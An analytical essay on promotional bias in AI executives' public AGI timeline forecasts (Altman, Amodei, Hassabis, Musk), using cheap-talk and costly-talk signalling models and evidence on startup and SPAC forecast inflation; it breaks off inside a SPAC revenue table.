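# Correcting company leaders' timeline forecasts for promotion, and eliciting what experts privately believe

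## Public forecasts, private beliefs and the reasons they differ

Companies often publicly predict when a technology they are developing will arrive, sometimes years before it works. Carmakers did this with self-driving cars, and the leaders of AI companies now do it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. These executives tend to know the technology better than their listeners do, but they also run companies that need capital, and an early date makes a company look like a better investment. Anyone planning around such a date has to ask how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the speaker's incentives.

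Four executives account for many of the AGI dates in the press. One is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, he told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during the coming presidential term, according to a New York Times story cited in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be a couple of years off (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). By August he had told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).

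Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, has said AGI "could come as early as 2026" (quoted in Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Forecasts by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, have varied more. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably a handful of years away. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he estimated five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October 2026.

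In April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In January 2026, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of that year, according to Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026). At the end of August, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal covered the post in *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026).

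Critics say such dates are a way to raise money. Barfield writes that they help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that the companies have made big investments which now "have to pay off". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says Musk's forecasts keep missing in the direction that raises his stock price. Marcus is a committed critic of the industry, and his evidence is a motive and a poor track record. That evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show that Musk privately expected a later date.

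### Two gaps

Three dates are in play, and arguments about hype tend to run them together. The public forecast is the date a person states where investors, customers, recruits or officials can hear it. The private belief is the date (or probability) the same person would give if nothing but accuracy depended on the answer. The outcome is when the thing actually happens. Call them *F*, *B* and *T*. Then the error a listener eventually sees splits into two parts:

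*T* − *F* = (*B* − *F*) + (*T* − *B*)

The error in a public forecast has two parts, the gap between what the speaker says and believes, and the gap between that belief and reality. Promotional bias is the part of the first gap that comes from what the speaker gains by being believed. People may also round, simplify or misspeak, which adds to the same gap. Sincere optimism belongs to the second gap and means that the speaker truly believes a forecast that is too early. Paying someone to be honest can shrink the first gap but not the second, because a sincere optimist is already saying what they think.

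A third source of early dates is selection, which works on groups of people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, offered it to Barfield as an explanation for the gap between company leaders and academics. Most academics in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that someone who is very optimistic about present techniques is probably more likely to join a company that is putting large resources into them. The gap could then exist even if everyone reported their real forecast.

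A toy example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose five researchers look at the same evidence and forecast 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, and the technology arrives in 2040. Their average forecast is exactly right. If the two with the earliest dates found AI companies and the other three stay at universities, the founders' average is mid-2032, seven and a half years early, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The academics' average is 2045, five years late.

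That last number matters because critics often treat academic opinion as the neutral baseline from which company leaders deviate. If believers tend to join companies and doubters tend to stay out, the difference between the two groups overstates the error of either one. The sorting is incomplete. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told AFP that scaling up large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, would not lead to human-level AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, given in an interview, is plausible, but he offered no measurement of how much of the gap it explains.

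### Why a missed date settles little

Suppose an executive announces in 2025 that a technology will arrive in 2027, and it arrives in 2033. Listeners see only a six-year miss. If the executive privately expected 2033, the whole miss is promotional. If they sincerely expected 2027, it is all optimism, and if they expected 2030, it is half of each. Selection is compatible with any of these cases, because it explains how someone with an early date came to run the company, but not whether they then gave investors an even earlier one. The miss could also be bad luck, since someone who gave 2027 a 60% chance expected to be wrong four times in ten.

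A long run of misses in the same direction is unlikely to be bad luck. It doesn't help choose among the other explanations, because a sincere optimist who doesn't learn would produce the same run as a promoter. Marcus remarks, perhaps ironically, on the "absolute confidence and sincerity" of Musk's delivery, but an outsider watching the clip can't tell whether Musk believes what he is saying or is just selling.

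A listener needs more than the forecast date and the outcome to distinguish selection from promotion. If the executive already believed in the same early date when they were a graduate student with no shares, that points to selection. If the date changes with the executive's financial stake or audience, that points to promotion.

### Who is listening

Critics think leaders' forecasts are aimed at investors, who give them a reason to name early dates. A return in three years is worth more than the same return in fifteen, so a company about to build AGI can ask a higher price for its shares. The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk posted in early 2026 that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. Tesla is publicly listed, so anyone who read the post could buy its shares. Hassabis seems less exposed to this pressure because Google funds DeepMind. But he also runs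 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 (Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). Its investors are betting on AI for designing medicines, so an early AGI date helps it only indirectly.

Recruiting probably gives leaders the same incentive. A researcher choosing between offers may want to work where the breakthrough happens, and part of the pay is often equity, whose value depends on what people believe about the company's future.

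Customers mostly do too, though they encourage leaders to create excitement more than to name a particular year. On 1 December 2026, Altman appeared with the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, which sells OpenAI's models, at one of that company's conferences. He predicted that another year of faster progress would transform people's expectations of AI before 2028, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). No event could disprove this prediction. A very precise early date might even hurt sales, if buyers decided to wait for the better product.

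Regulation makes forecasts difficult to correct because it gives leaders reasons to name both early and late dates. An early date can win a leader attention and influence over the rules. Kersting suspects that warnings of danger serve the same end, by implying that the technology is so dangerous that only its makers can handle it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. But an early date can also bring unwanted restrictions, so a leader who hopes to avoid them gains by saying that the worrying systems are far off. Liability is another reason to name a later date, since an executive who has publicly predicted a dangerous capability for next year will find it hard to tell a court that nobody saw it coming.

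Hassabis's statements show how hard it is to tell whether incentives push one person's public forecasts earlier or later. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This is an unusually open admission that he chose words for their effect on an audience, but it concerns his tone, and he did not say he had moved a date. He also argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and someone who fears hasty rules has a reason to sound less urgent.

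One speech can also reach several audiences. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group to build data centres in India the day before Altman's keynote there. In the keynote, he asked for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. The same forecast of a "couple of years" supported both the commercial partnership and the request to governments, and it isn't obvious which, if either, influenced the forecast.

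### Forecasts, goals and possibilities

Some of the gap between what leaders believe and what they say comes from reading goals and claims about possibility as forecasts. Musk's April 2024 statement was a forecast, since he called it his guess and said "probably". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was stating a goal when he told TIME that the company aims to automate the work of an AI researcher, and a company may sensibly set a goal that it expects to miss. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is a claim about what is possible, and it gives the early end of a range but not the middle.

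A leader's public forecast can mislead listeners by years without being false. If an executive privately gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 90% chance by the end of 2050, she can truthfully say either that it could arrive by 2027 or that she expects it around 2032. A listener who mistakes the first statement for the second will think she expects AGI five years earlier than she does. Whether to call this promotional bias depends on why she chose the first statement. If she always gives investors the early date, she has probably noticed that it makes AGI seem closer to them.

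News reporting distorts these forecasts further. Infobae's headline attributes to Altman the claim that OpenAI is 80% of the way to AGI, but the article attributes the figure to Mark Chen, the company's head of research. It is an internal estimate on a scale that nobody has defined. Mint quotes Musk's Davos prediction in ten words but describes it as seven, so the quotation may have dropped qualifiers such as "might". Reports also disagree about Hassabis's past forecasts. The Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* says that earlier in 2026 he thought AGI was three to five years away, while Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give longer windows from the same months.

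Company leaders also differ in what they are forecasting. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hassabis requires the full cognitive range of the human brain, and he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. (Exame describes a different version, with a 1901 cutoff and Einstein's discoveries of 1905.) Amodei has spoken of AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. A system that did most office work well but could not have derived general relativity might meet OpenAI's definition and fail Hassabis's test, so Altman's forecast of 2026 and Hassabis's of 2028 or 2029 do not necessarily contradict each other. Altman himself does not always distinguish the terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman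 About DevDay*, he lists "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" together when asked for the idea behind the company's deals.

A loose definition also lets the forecaster decide whether his own forecast came true. Altman's statement to TIME was about a system that *he* would consider AGI, and he said that the ability he associates most closely with AGI is inventing new things, which is not quite the company's definition. If he declares success in December, a sceptic can dispute the label but cannot easily show that the forecast failed. Loose definitions also make it harder for critics to compare forecasts. Marcus treats Musk's 2024 and 2026 predictions as one prediction with the date pushed back from 2025 to 2027, but "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital at a superhuman level" are different thresholds, and the second leaves out physical work. The predictions are suspiciously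 similar, but the change in dates cannot be read as a simple two-year delay.

Vague timelines help in much the same way. Axios points out that "a few years" is soon enough to tempt people and far enough away that most of them will have forgotten the promise by then.

### Why listen to them at all

Company leaders' forecasts still contain useful information, because leaders see results months before the public does. In April 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models due later that year, as Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Altman's confident statement of January 2025 came weeks after OpenAI announced the results of o3, a model trained to reason through problems at length, so new evidence explains his change of tone at least as well as a new need for cash does.

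Leaders also decide what gets built. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough computing power for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and the company had shut down video generation. When a leader says what will exist next year, the forecast is partly a plan, because the leader can move money to make it come true. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that even if Altman and Amodei are too optimistic and AGI comes much later, the event would be so large that people should prepare for it, as they would for a chance of another giant pandemic.

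Leaders' inside knowledge is most useful for short-range forecasts. Seeing the next model helps them predict next year, but it helps much less in judging whether the same methods will keep working for another five years. Leaders with comparable access disagree about that. At the India summit in February 2026, Hassabis questioned whether current architectures could reach AGI at all, and the next day Altman spoke of superintelligence within a couple of years.

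## How a stake in the answer changes what a forecaster says

Economists usually study this problem with financial analysts rather than company leaders. The analyst knows more than the people who have to act, and gains if they act on something a little rosier than the truth. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled the case where a statement has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. They found that the speaker can convey only a rough range, but can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

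### When words are free

Suppose a technology will arrive between 2027 and 2047, and investors think every date in that window is equally likely. The company's leader knows the date. Investors want to plan for the true date, and their loss is the square of the number of years by which they miss it, so a four-year miss is four times as bad as a two-year miss. The leader's loss works the same way, except that she wants investors to plan for a date two years before the true one. She doesn't want them to plan for a date much earlier than that, perhaps because investors who come in a decade too soon will want their money back before there is a product.

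In the standard version of the model, the state of the world runs from 0 to 1. Here 0 stands for 2047 and 1 for 2027, so a higher number means an earlier date. The leader's bias, *b*, is two years out of twenty, or 0.1.

Honest reporting of exact dates soon breaks down. A leader who knew the date was 2036 would say 2034 if investors believed whatever she said. Once investors caught on, they would add the two years back, so she would say 2032, and they would add four. Naming an earlier date carries no penalty in itself, so nothing stops the escalation.

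A vaguer language can survive. Say the leader only ever uses two phrases, "soon" and "not soon", and switches between them at some cut-off *c*. Investors who hear "not soon" plan for the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and those who hear "soon" plan for the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The language holds together only if a leader exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which phrase she uses. Her favourite response is *c* + *b*, so that point has to lie halfway between the two plans:

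*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, so "soon" covers 2027 to 2041 and "not soon" covers 2041 to 2047. Investors plan for 2034 when they hear "soon" and for 2044 when they hear "not soon". A leader who knows the date is 2041 would like them to plan for 2039, which is five years from both 2034 and 2044. Leaders with earlier dates prefer "soon" and those with later dates prefer "not soon", so no leader gains by using the wrong phrase.

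A third phrase won't fit. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. Here that is 0.4, so even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. If a leader wants investors' estimate to be five years too early in a window of twenty, *b* is 0.25, and the second range would have to be wider than the first by the entire scale. That leaves no room for "not soon", so the leader can tell investors nothing.

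Of the two surviving phrases, "not soon" narrows the date to a six-year range, while "soon" narrows it only to a fourteen-year range. A leader who knows the technology will arrive in 2028 cannot distinguish herself from one who knows it will arrive in 2040, because the second leader would copy any phrase the first one used.

In this model, a biased speaker like the leader would also be better off if she could commit to telling the truth, but she can't. Using two phrases cuts the investors' typical error from about 5.8 years to about 3.5. If she could commit, their error would be zero and her own expected loss would fall from about 16 to 4 (in squared years), because only the two-year gap between the truth and what she wants investors to believe would remain.

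In another outcome, which economists call babbling and which is always stable, the leader says anything and investors ignore her. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a condition for choosing between such outcomes: the speaker with the least flattering news shouldn't want to admit it. If investors ignored everyone, they would plan for 2037. A leader who knew the date was 2047 would want them to plan for 2045, so she would rather admit the true date and have them plan for that year, and they would have good reason to believe her. Babbling therefore fails this condition. With the two phrases in use, investors would plan for 2044 in her case, only a year from what she wants, so she has no reason to admit the true date.

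*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listeners', as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But speakers still revealed more of the truth than their theory implies, apparently because some people dislike lying even when there is no penalty for it.

### When lies cost something and some people believe them

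Cheap talk explains why forecasts are vague, but not why their dates are too early. Investors in the model know the leader's bias and allow for it, so on average they aren't fooled. The words are also arbitrary. Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, Columbia lecture slides with the same title as Wolitzky's, that the speaker could use the names of football teams. A forecast can be literally too early only if a date already means something to someone before the model's game starts.

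*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models two conditions, either of which is enough to produce inflated statements. The first is that a speaker who makes a false statement may face legal penalties, have to work to make it plausible, or have a guilty conscience. The second is that some listeners may simply believe what they hear. In the model, a listener who understands the inflation can recover exactly what the speaker knows.

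Suppose first that leaders dislike lying and that no listeners are credulous. Let *k* measure how much a leader minds making a false statement relative to how much she minds a response she doesn't want. Suppose leaders in general name dates *v* years too early and investors add *v* years back. A leader who names a date one day earlier still gets investors to plan for a day earlier, which benefits her in proportion to *b*, but she also tells a slightly bigger lie, which she minds in proportion to *k* times *v*. The two effects balance when *v* = *b*/*k*. If she wants investors to be two years early (*b* = 2) and *k* is 1, leaders name dates about two years too early. If *k* is a half, they name dates four years too early.

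In the exact solution, a leader with the latest possible date doesn't inflate, and inflation rises quickly towards *b*/*k* as the leader's date gets earlier. In the two-year case, a leader whose date is only three years before the latest possible one already inflates by about 1.8 years.

A leader gains nothing by shortening her forecast if investors correct for it, but she loses if she stops. Suppose she privately expects 2036 and says 2036. Investors who are used to leaders shortening their forecasts by two years will assume she expects 2038. Her honesty makes her company look worse, at least to the sophisticated part of her audience, and a rival who expects 2037 and says 2035 now sounds better than she does. Even a scrupulous executive therefore has a reason to shorten her forecast, and she might fairly argue that this doesn't mislead anyone who knows how the industry talks.

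Kartik and colleagues' second example drops the lying cost and assumes that a fraction *α* of listeners take statements literally. A leader who cares about the average response, as someone selling shares to a whole market might, inflates her forecast by *b*/*α*, where *b* is her bias, or how much earlier than the truth she wants that response to be. If her bias is two years and half the market is credulous, she names a date four years too early. Credulous investors act on that date, sophisticated investors act on the true one, and the average is two years early, as she wanted.

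A company leader exaggerates her forecast more when fewer investors take it literally. If only one investor in five does, she has to move that investor's estimate by ten years to shift the average by two. Forecasts would therefore be more exaggerated in a better-educated market, and the few people who still believed them would be hurt more.

This also reverses the earlier conclusion that the leader would gladly commit herself to honesty, which assumed that she could exaggerate without penalty and that all her listeners were alert to it. When a minority of the market is credulous, exaggerating gets her the response she wants, so she has no reason to give it up voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues conclude from this that regulators may have to force investment banks to separate research from deal-making, because the banks profit from keeping the two together.

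She does less well in a private pitch to a single investor who may or may not be credulous. Kartik and colleagues find the same inflation of *b*/*α* there, but with only one investor, there are no differing responses to average out to the date she wants. With *α* at a half, an investor who sees through the claim plans for the true date, two years later than she would like, and one who believes it plans for a date two years too early for her.

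These results all depend on speakers having room to exaggerate, but a forecast date can't be earlier than today. Kartik and colleagues note that when the scale has an upper end, speakers near it run out of room and make the same statement. A leader who expects 2036 can say 2032, but one who expects next year can hardly go any earlier, so leaders with different early expectations end up giving the same date. Musk's January 2026 forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of that year is close to this limit. Even a listener who knew exactly how much he tends to exaggerate might not be able to tell whether he privately expected 2027 or 2030.

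### Track records and the competition for attention

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that concern for her reputation often doesn't keep a forecaster honest, even if she will make more forecasts later. The forecasters in their model have no stake in the date itself. They only want people to think they are well informed, or to win a forecasting contest.

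Suppose everyone's shared expectation is 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2035. If she announces it and people assume she is honest, they can infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects the true date to be nearer 2035, so she expects her evidence to look five years off. She would seem better informed if people thought it had pointed to 2035. She therefore announces the middle of 2037, halfway between 2035 and the shared 2040, because an honest forecaster with evidence for 2035 would announce that date.

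So a forecaster who cares about her record moves the date she gives towards what people already expect. Once the audience realises this, it stops taking her exact date seriously. This resembles the two-phrase language, because she can credibly say that her evidence points earlier than the consensus, but not how much earlier.

Competition pushes the other way when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize and those who tie must share it. A small shift away from her honest forecast, in the direction away from the crowd, barely lowers a forecaster's chance of being right and noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share with. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives in one model. If she cares only about the contest and her honest forecast would put 50 per cent of the weight on her own evidence, their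 formula raises that to 62 per cent, and she announces a date close to the start of 2034.

To see which motive was stronger in practice, Marinovic and colleagues used forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected each year from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, when the best weight was about 0.13. This fits a contest for attention, but Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that it fits overconfidence equally well. Forecasters who start from different assumptions would also appear to exaggerate.

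Neither concern for reputation nor competition for attention inherently favours early dates. Concern for reputation pulls a forecaster towards what her audience expects, so it restrains a leader whose listeners think AGI is decades away much more than one whose listeners expect it in 2028. A contest rewards standing out in either direction, so a sceptic who says "not this century" may be competing for attention just as hard as an executive who says "next year". It takes a stake in the answer to bias forecasts on average. When Marinovic and colleagues add such a stake to their model, this bias appears, and it is larger when the forecaster has better private information, as company insiders may.

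Concern for reputation distorts a forecast less when the public knows little, because the forecaster has no consensus to follow and so has little reason to misreport what she thinks. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that forecasters told the truth more often when uncertainty was greater and when their evaluators expected honesty. AGI dates are extremely uncertain, which weakens this source of distortion.

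### When the date falls after the money is raised

Concern for her track record gives a forecaster a reason to be accurate only if someone checks her forecasts while she still cares about the record. An executive who uses a forecast for 2035 to raise money in 2027 benefits eight years before anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome. By then she may have sold her shares or left the company.

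The lying-cost model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the only deterrent to a false forecast is embarrassment when the date passes, and the leader gives that embarrassment a quarter of the weight because it is so distant. Then *k* falls from 1 to ¼, and inflation rises from two years to eight. The real effect should be smaller, because conscience and legal risk can deter a leader before the date arrives. Rewards for accuracy that are paid years later are discounted in the same way.

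Leaders have a reason to limit their exaggeration, because an earlier date can be proved wrong sooner. A leader who exaggerates by saying "next year" will be wrong next year, possibly in the middle of the next funding round. The most useful date for her is early enough to excite investors but late enough to fall after they have invested, and once the round closes she can name another. Leaders who did this would keep forecasting a date two or three years away as time passed, though sincere optimists could do the same.

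When nobody checks a forecast against the outcome, what a forecaster says depends on how much she knows about her own ability. The forecasters Marinovic and colleagues describe are unsure how good their information is, and they would repeat the consensus because departing from it might reveal that their evidence is noisy. Marinovic and colleagues also discuss a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers know how good their information is and observers never see the result. Those managers exaggerate because a bold position makes them look confident. Company leaders seem closer to this second case, because people assume they have seen something in the laboratory and repeating the consensus would suggest they haven't.

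A speaker may also build a good record in order to mislead people later. Kartik and colleagues mention an early model by Sobel in which listeners don't know whether a speaker shares their interests. A speaker who doesn't share them tells the truth for a while to gain credibility, then uses it to deceive them late in the game. So a leader who has been right about her company's last few products has earned some trust about the next one. The same record is weaker support for an AGI date that she announces just before a very large sale of shares, when she could gain enough from a single exaggeration to make up for years of honesty.

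### How far company leaders fit

The cheap-talk example makes the strong assumption that the leader wants investors to expect a date two years too early, and no earlier. If she instead wants them to believe in the earliest possible date whatever the truth is, Wolitzky gives this as a case where investors learn nothing from her forecast in any stable outcome. Real leaders probably fall in between. One who needs a single round of funding to survive is close to wanting the earliest belief regardless of the truth, while one with a secure parent company has more to lose from disappointed expectations.

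Even a leader of the first kind may be credible when she compares two things. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. A buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that either good is excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, since a sale of either pays the same. In the example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a chief executive may deserve more trust when she says that coding agents will work before household robots than when she gives a year for either, provided she earns about as much from both. Wolitzky warns that the result may be fragile, because a slight preference for selling one good could determine what the seller says.

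These models mostly allow only one statement, but leaders make dozens. Repetition lets listeners build up a record, and conversation can do more. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proved that long conversations can achieve things that a single message can't, even when only one side has inside knowledge. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to Crawford and Sobel's game and found improvements for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35, including those above 0.25, where a single statement conveys nothing. An investor who can question a leader over several meetings is in a better position than someone watching her keynote.

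Having several audiences can make a public statement more honest. Suppose the leader wants investors to plan for a date two years too early and regulators to plan for one two years too late, and cares equally about both. If both groups hear the same statement and respond to it in the same way, her incentives cancel and her best policy is to tell the truth. Speaking to each group privately, she would give investors a date earlier than she believes and regulators a later one. The incentives don't cancel if she cares more about one group, or if an early date helps her with both, as it may when she is asking governments for land and electricity.

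Listeners in the basic model also know the size of the speaker's bias, but they rarely know the size of a chief executive's. An audience that can't tell a promoter from a neutral forecaster should trust late dates more than early ones. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the speaker may be biased or neutral. Unwelcome news is credible in that model because a biased speaker has no reason to invent it, but listeners can't distinguish a neutral speaker's good news from a biased speaker's. So when the head of an AI company doubts that current methods will reach AGI, as Hassabis did in February 2026, his doubt carries some credibility, though less if he also hopes to calm regulators.

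These models fit company leaders worst in assuming that the speaker knows the truth, or at least weighs her evidence correctly. An investor who knew a real leader's incentives perfectly could correct for her exaggeration and recover exactly the date she believes, but if she is sincerely overoptimistic, that date is still too early.

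## How large promotional bias is where it has been measured

Revenue and profit forecasts are the easiest to check, because a company's accounts later show what it earned. Researchers usually find that these forecasts were too high, but the error combines promotion with sincere optimism and bad luck. A few studies isolate promotion better by testing whether the error changes with the forecaster's incentives, or by comparing two statements from the same person.

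### Start-ups and their investors

Start-ups that want venture capital usually show investors a plan covering several years. *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand, 2007) compared such plans from American companies with their actual results. On average, the companies' profit forecasts were too high by 35 per cent one year ahead, 67 per cent three years ahead and 122 per cent five years ahead, according to IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary from Dávila's business school.

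In the one-year forecasts, companies underestimated both revenue and costs, but they underestimated costs by more, so their profit forecasts were too high. In the longer forecasts they overestimated both, and revenue by more. The summary suggests that these errors could be strategic. Low costs next year make a company look careful with cash, modest revenue next year shows that it needs new money, and a large profit in year five makes it look worth funding. This explanation is hard to test because it treats both low and high revenue forecasts as salesmanship. The long-range cost errors also have a simpler explanation. A company that sells far less than it planned will hire fewer people, so its costs will be lower than forecast even if nobody biased the cost forecast on purpose.

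Mokwa and Sievers, in *Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups*, used venture investors' internal files and found a different pattern in Germany. Start-ups there overestimated revenue at every horizon from one to five years but underestimated profit one year ahead. Their founders presumably wanted to impress investors as much as American founders did, so it's hard to see why the same motive would produce opposite errors about next year. Teams with management experience overestimated more than other teams. That is evidence against simple naivety as the explanation, though experienced managers may just be more confident.

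The American study also compared biotech companies with retailers. Biotech companies overestimated revenue by 49 per cent one year ahead and by 305 per cent five years ahead. Retailers' forecasts were 41 per cent too low at one year and only 3 per cent too high at five. IESE Insight takes this as a sign that managers exaggerate more when investors can't easily catch them. But biotech founders know less about their own future revenue, which may depend on a drug trial that hasn't started, so sincere optimism could also lead them to larger errors.

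The rise from 49 to 305 per cent also doesn't show that they exaggerated more about the distant future, because a constant yearly exaggeration compounds. If the ratio of projected to actual revenue grows by 32 per cent a year, projected revenue will be about four times actual revenue after five years, or about 300 per cent too high.

Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2020), in *The sandwich game*, looked at what companies tell investors who have already put money in. They obtained 320 one-year revenue forecasts that 82 companies had sent privately to one European venture capital firm. About two thirds of the forecasts were too high. To keep a few extreme cases from dominating, they measured the error as

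(forecast − actual) / (forecast + actual)

which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a company that expected sales and made none. The average was 0.10, equivalent to a forecast 22 per cent above actual revenue (1.10/0.90). With ordinary percentage errors, the average overshoot would have been 605 per cent, because one company had forecast more than 1,400 times what it earned.

The size of the bias also depended on whose files the forecasts came from. A second sample contained 148 forecasts that 51 companies sent to a venture capital firm in another country. The average there was 0.03, or about 6 per cent too high.

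If promotion caused most of the error, forecasts should be most inflated when a company is raising money. The evidence is mixed. In the first sample, forecasts for the year of the original investment were about 38 per cent too high, well above the overall average. But Collewaert and colleagues found no sign that forecasts were higher in years when a company raised a new round, after allowing for its age, size and other characteristics.

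Their main result is that, with the same kind of adjustment, founders who were still chief executive overshot by about 15 per cent and hired chief executives by about 27 per cent. Collewaert and colleagues argue that founders are, if anything, more overconfident than hired managers, so their lower forecasts probably reflect a greater fear of losing the investor's trust.

The adjustment matters a great deal here, because in the raw figures from both samples, founders' forecasts were slightly more inflated than hired managers'. Founders tend to run younger and smaller companies, which overshoot more. The adjusted result also conflicts with *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, which finds that founders of large listed American companies are more likely than other chief executives to issue earnings forecasts that are too high. A listener therefore has little reason to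 trust a founder's forecast more or less than a hired manager's.

### An experiment with a known belief

The researchers in these field studies don't know what the managers privately expected. Collewaert and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they told participants what to expect. They asked 198 people with experience of running a business to imagine being the chief executive of a company whose revenue next year could range from $750,000 to $900,000, with a best estimate of $800,000. Each participant then chose a forecast to show investors.

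One group read that they wanted investors to find them trustworthy and that investors would quickly notice an inaccurate forecast. Their forecasts averaged about $822,000, or 3 per cent above the best estimate. The other group read that they wanted to appear extremely ambitious and that investors couldn't tell if a forecast was wrong. Their forecasts averaged about $846,000, or 6 per cent above the best estimate.

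Sincere optimism can't easily explain these figures, because everyone had the same best estimate. Some of the excess may still be innocent, since some participants may have thought the midpoint of the range was a fair forecast. That midpoint was $825,000, very close to what the first group reported. The difference of about $24,000 between the groups is better evidence of deliberate shading, because participants were randomly assigned to the version they read.

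The result came from a hypothetical scenario in which one group was told to look ambitious, and participants had no real investor to deceive or money to gain. So the experiment shows that people with business experience will knowingly report more than their best estimate, but not how much an executive would inflate a forecast to close a large funding round.

Collewaert and colleagues interviewed an entrepreneur who called his forecast of 8 million in revenue for 2023 "an engineered number" and said he would have had no funding if he had forecast 3 million. He insisted that the figure wasn't wrong, because he had a rationale for reaching it. Some investors told the researchers that they wanted ambitious plans, partly to keep the company moving fast. If both sides treat a forecast partly as a target, it can be far too high without misleading either of them.

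### Companies that listed through cash shells

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) sells shares to the public before it has a business, then looks for a private company to merge with. The merger puts the private company on the stock exchange. The SPAC's sponsor, who typically receives a fifth of its shares, profits only if a merger goes through, and usually has 18 to 24 months to find one. The sponsor and the private company therefore both want shareholders to like the deal. They can show shareholders long-range projections, which companies in ordinary listings tend to leave out for fear of lawsuits.

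Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues studied SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021 in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022). The company gave projections in 80 per cent of these mergers, reaching four years ahead on average. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2022), they call this surprising because listed companies rarely share expectations more than a year or two ahead.

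Only 35 per cent of the companies with observable later revenue met or beat their projections. If the companies had published honest middle estimates, about half should have done so. The projected growth was also about three times what comparable companies achieved, which shows that the projections were unusual but not that anyone disbelieved them. Companies with wilder plans may have selected themselves into SPACs because a SPAC let them publish those plans. Sponsors who had run only one SPAC missed by larger percentages than those who had run several. Repeat sponsors may have been protecting their reputations, or may have been better at picking companies.

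Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, measured how large the misses were. (An earlier version had the livelier title *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*.) For 231 companies, they compared the revenue forecast for the first financial year after the merger with the actual figure. The average forecast was 119 per cent too high, but the median was only 5 per cent too high. Most of the average came from the companies that projected the fastest growth:

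| Companies, grouped by projected growth | Average projected growth per year | Average first-year revenue overshoot | Average revenue in the year before the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest quarter | 8% | 26% | $670 million |
| Second quarter | 24% | 25% | $330 million |
| Third quarter | 57% | 44% | $161 million |
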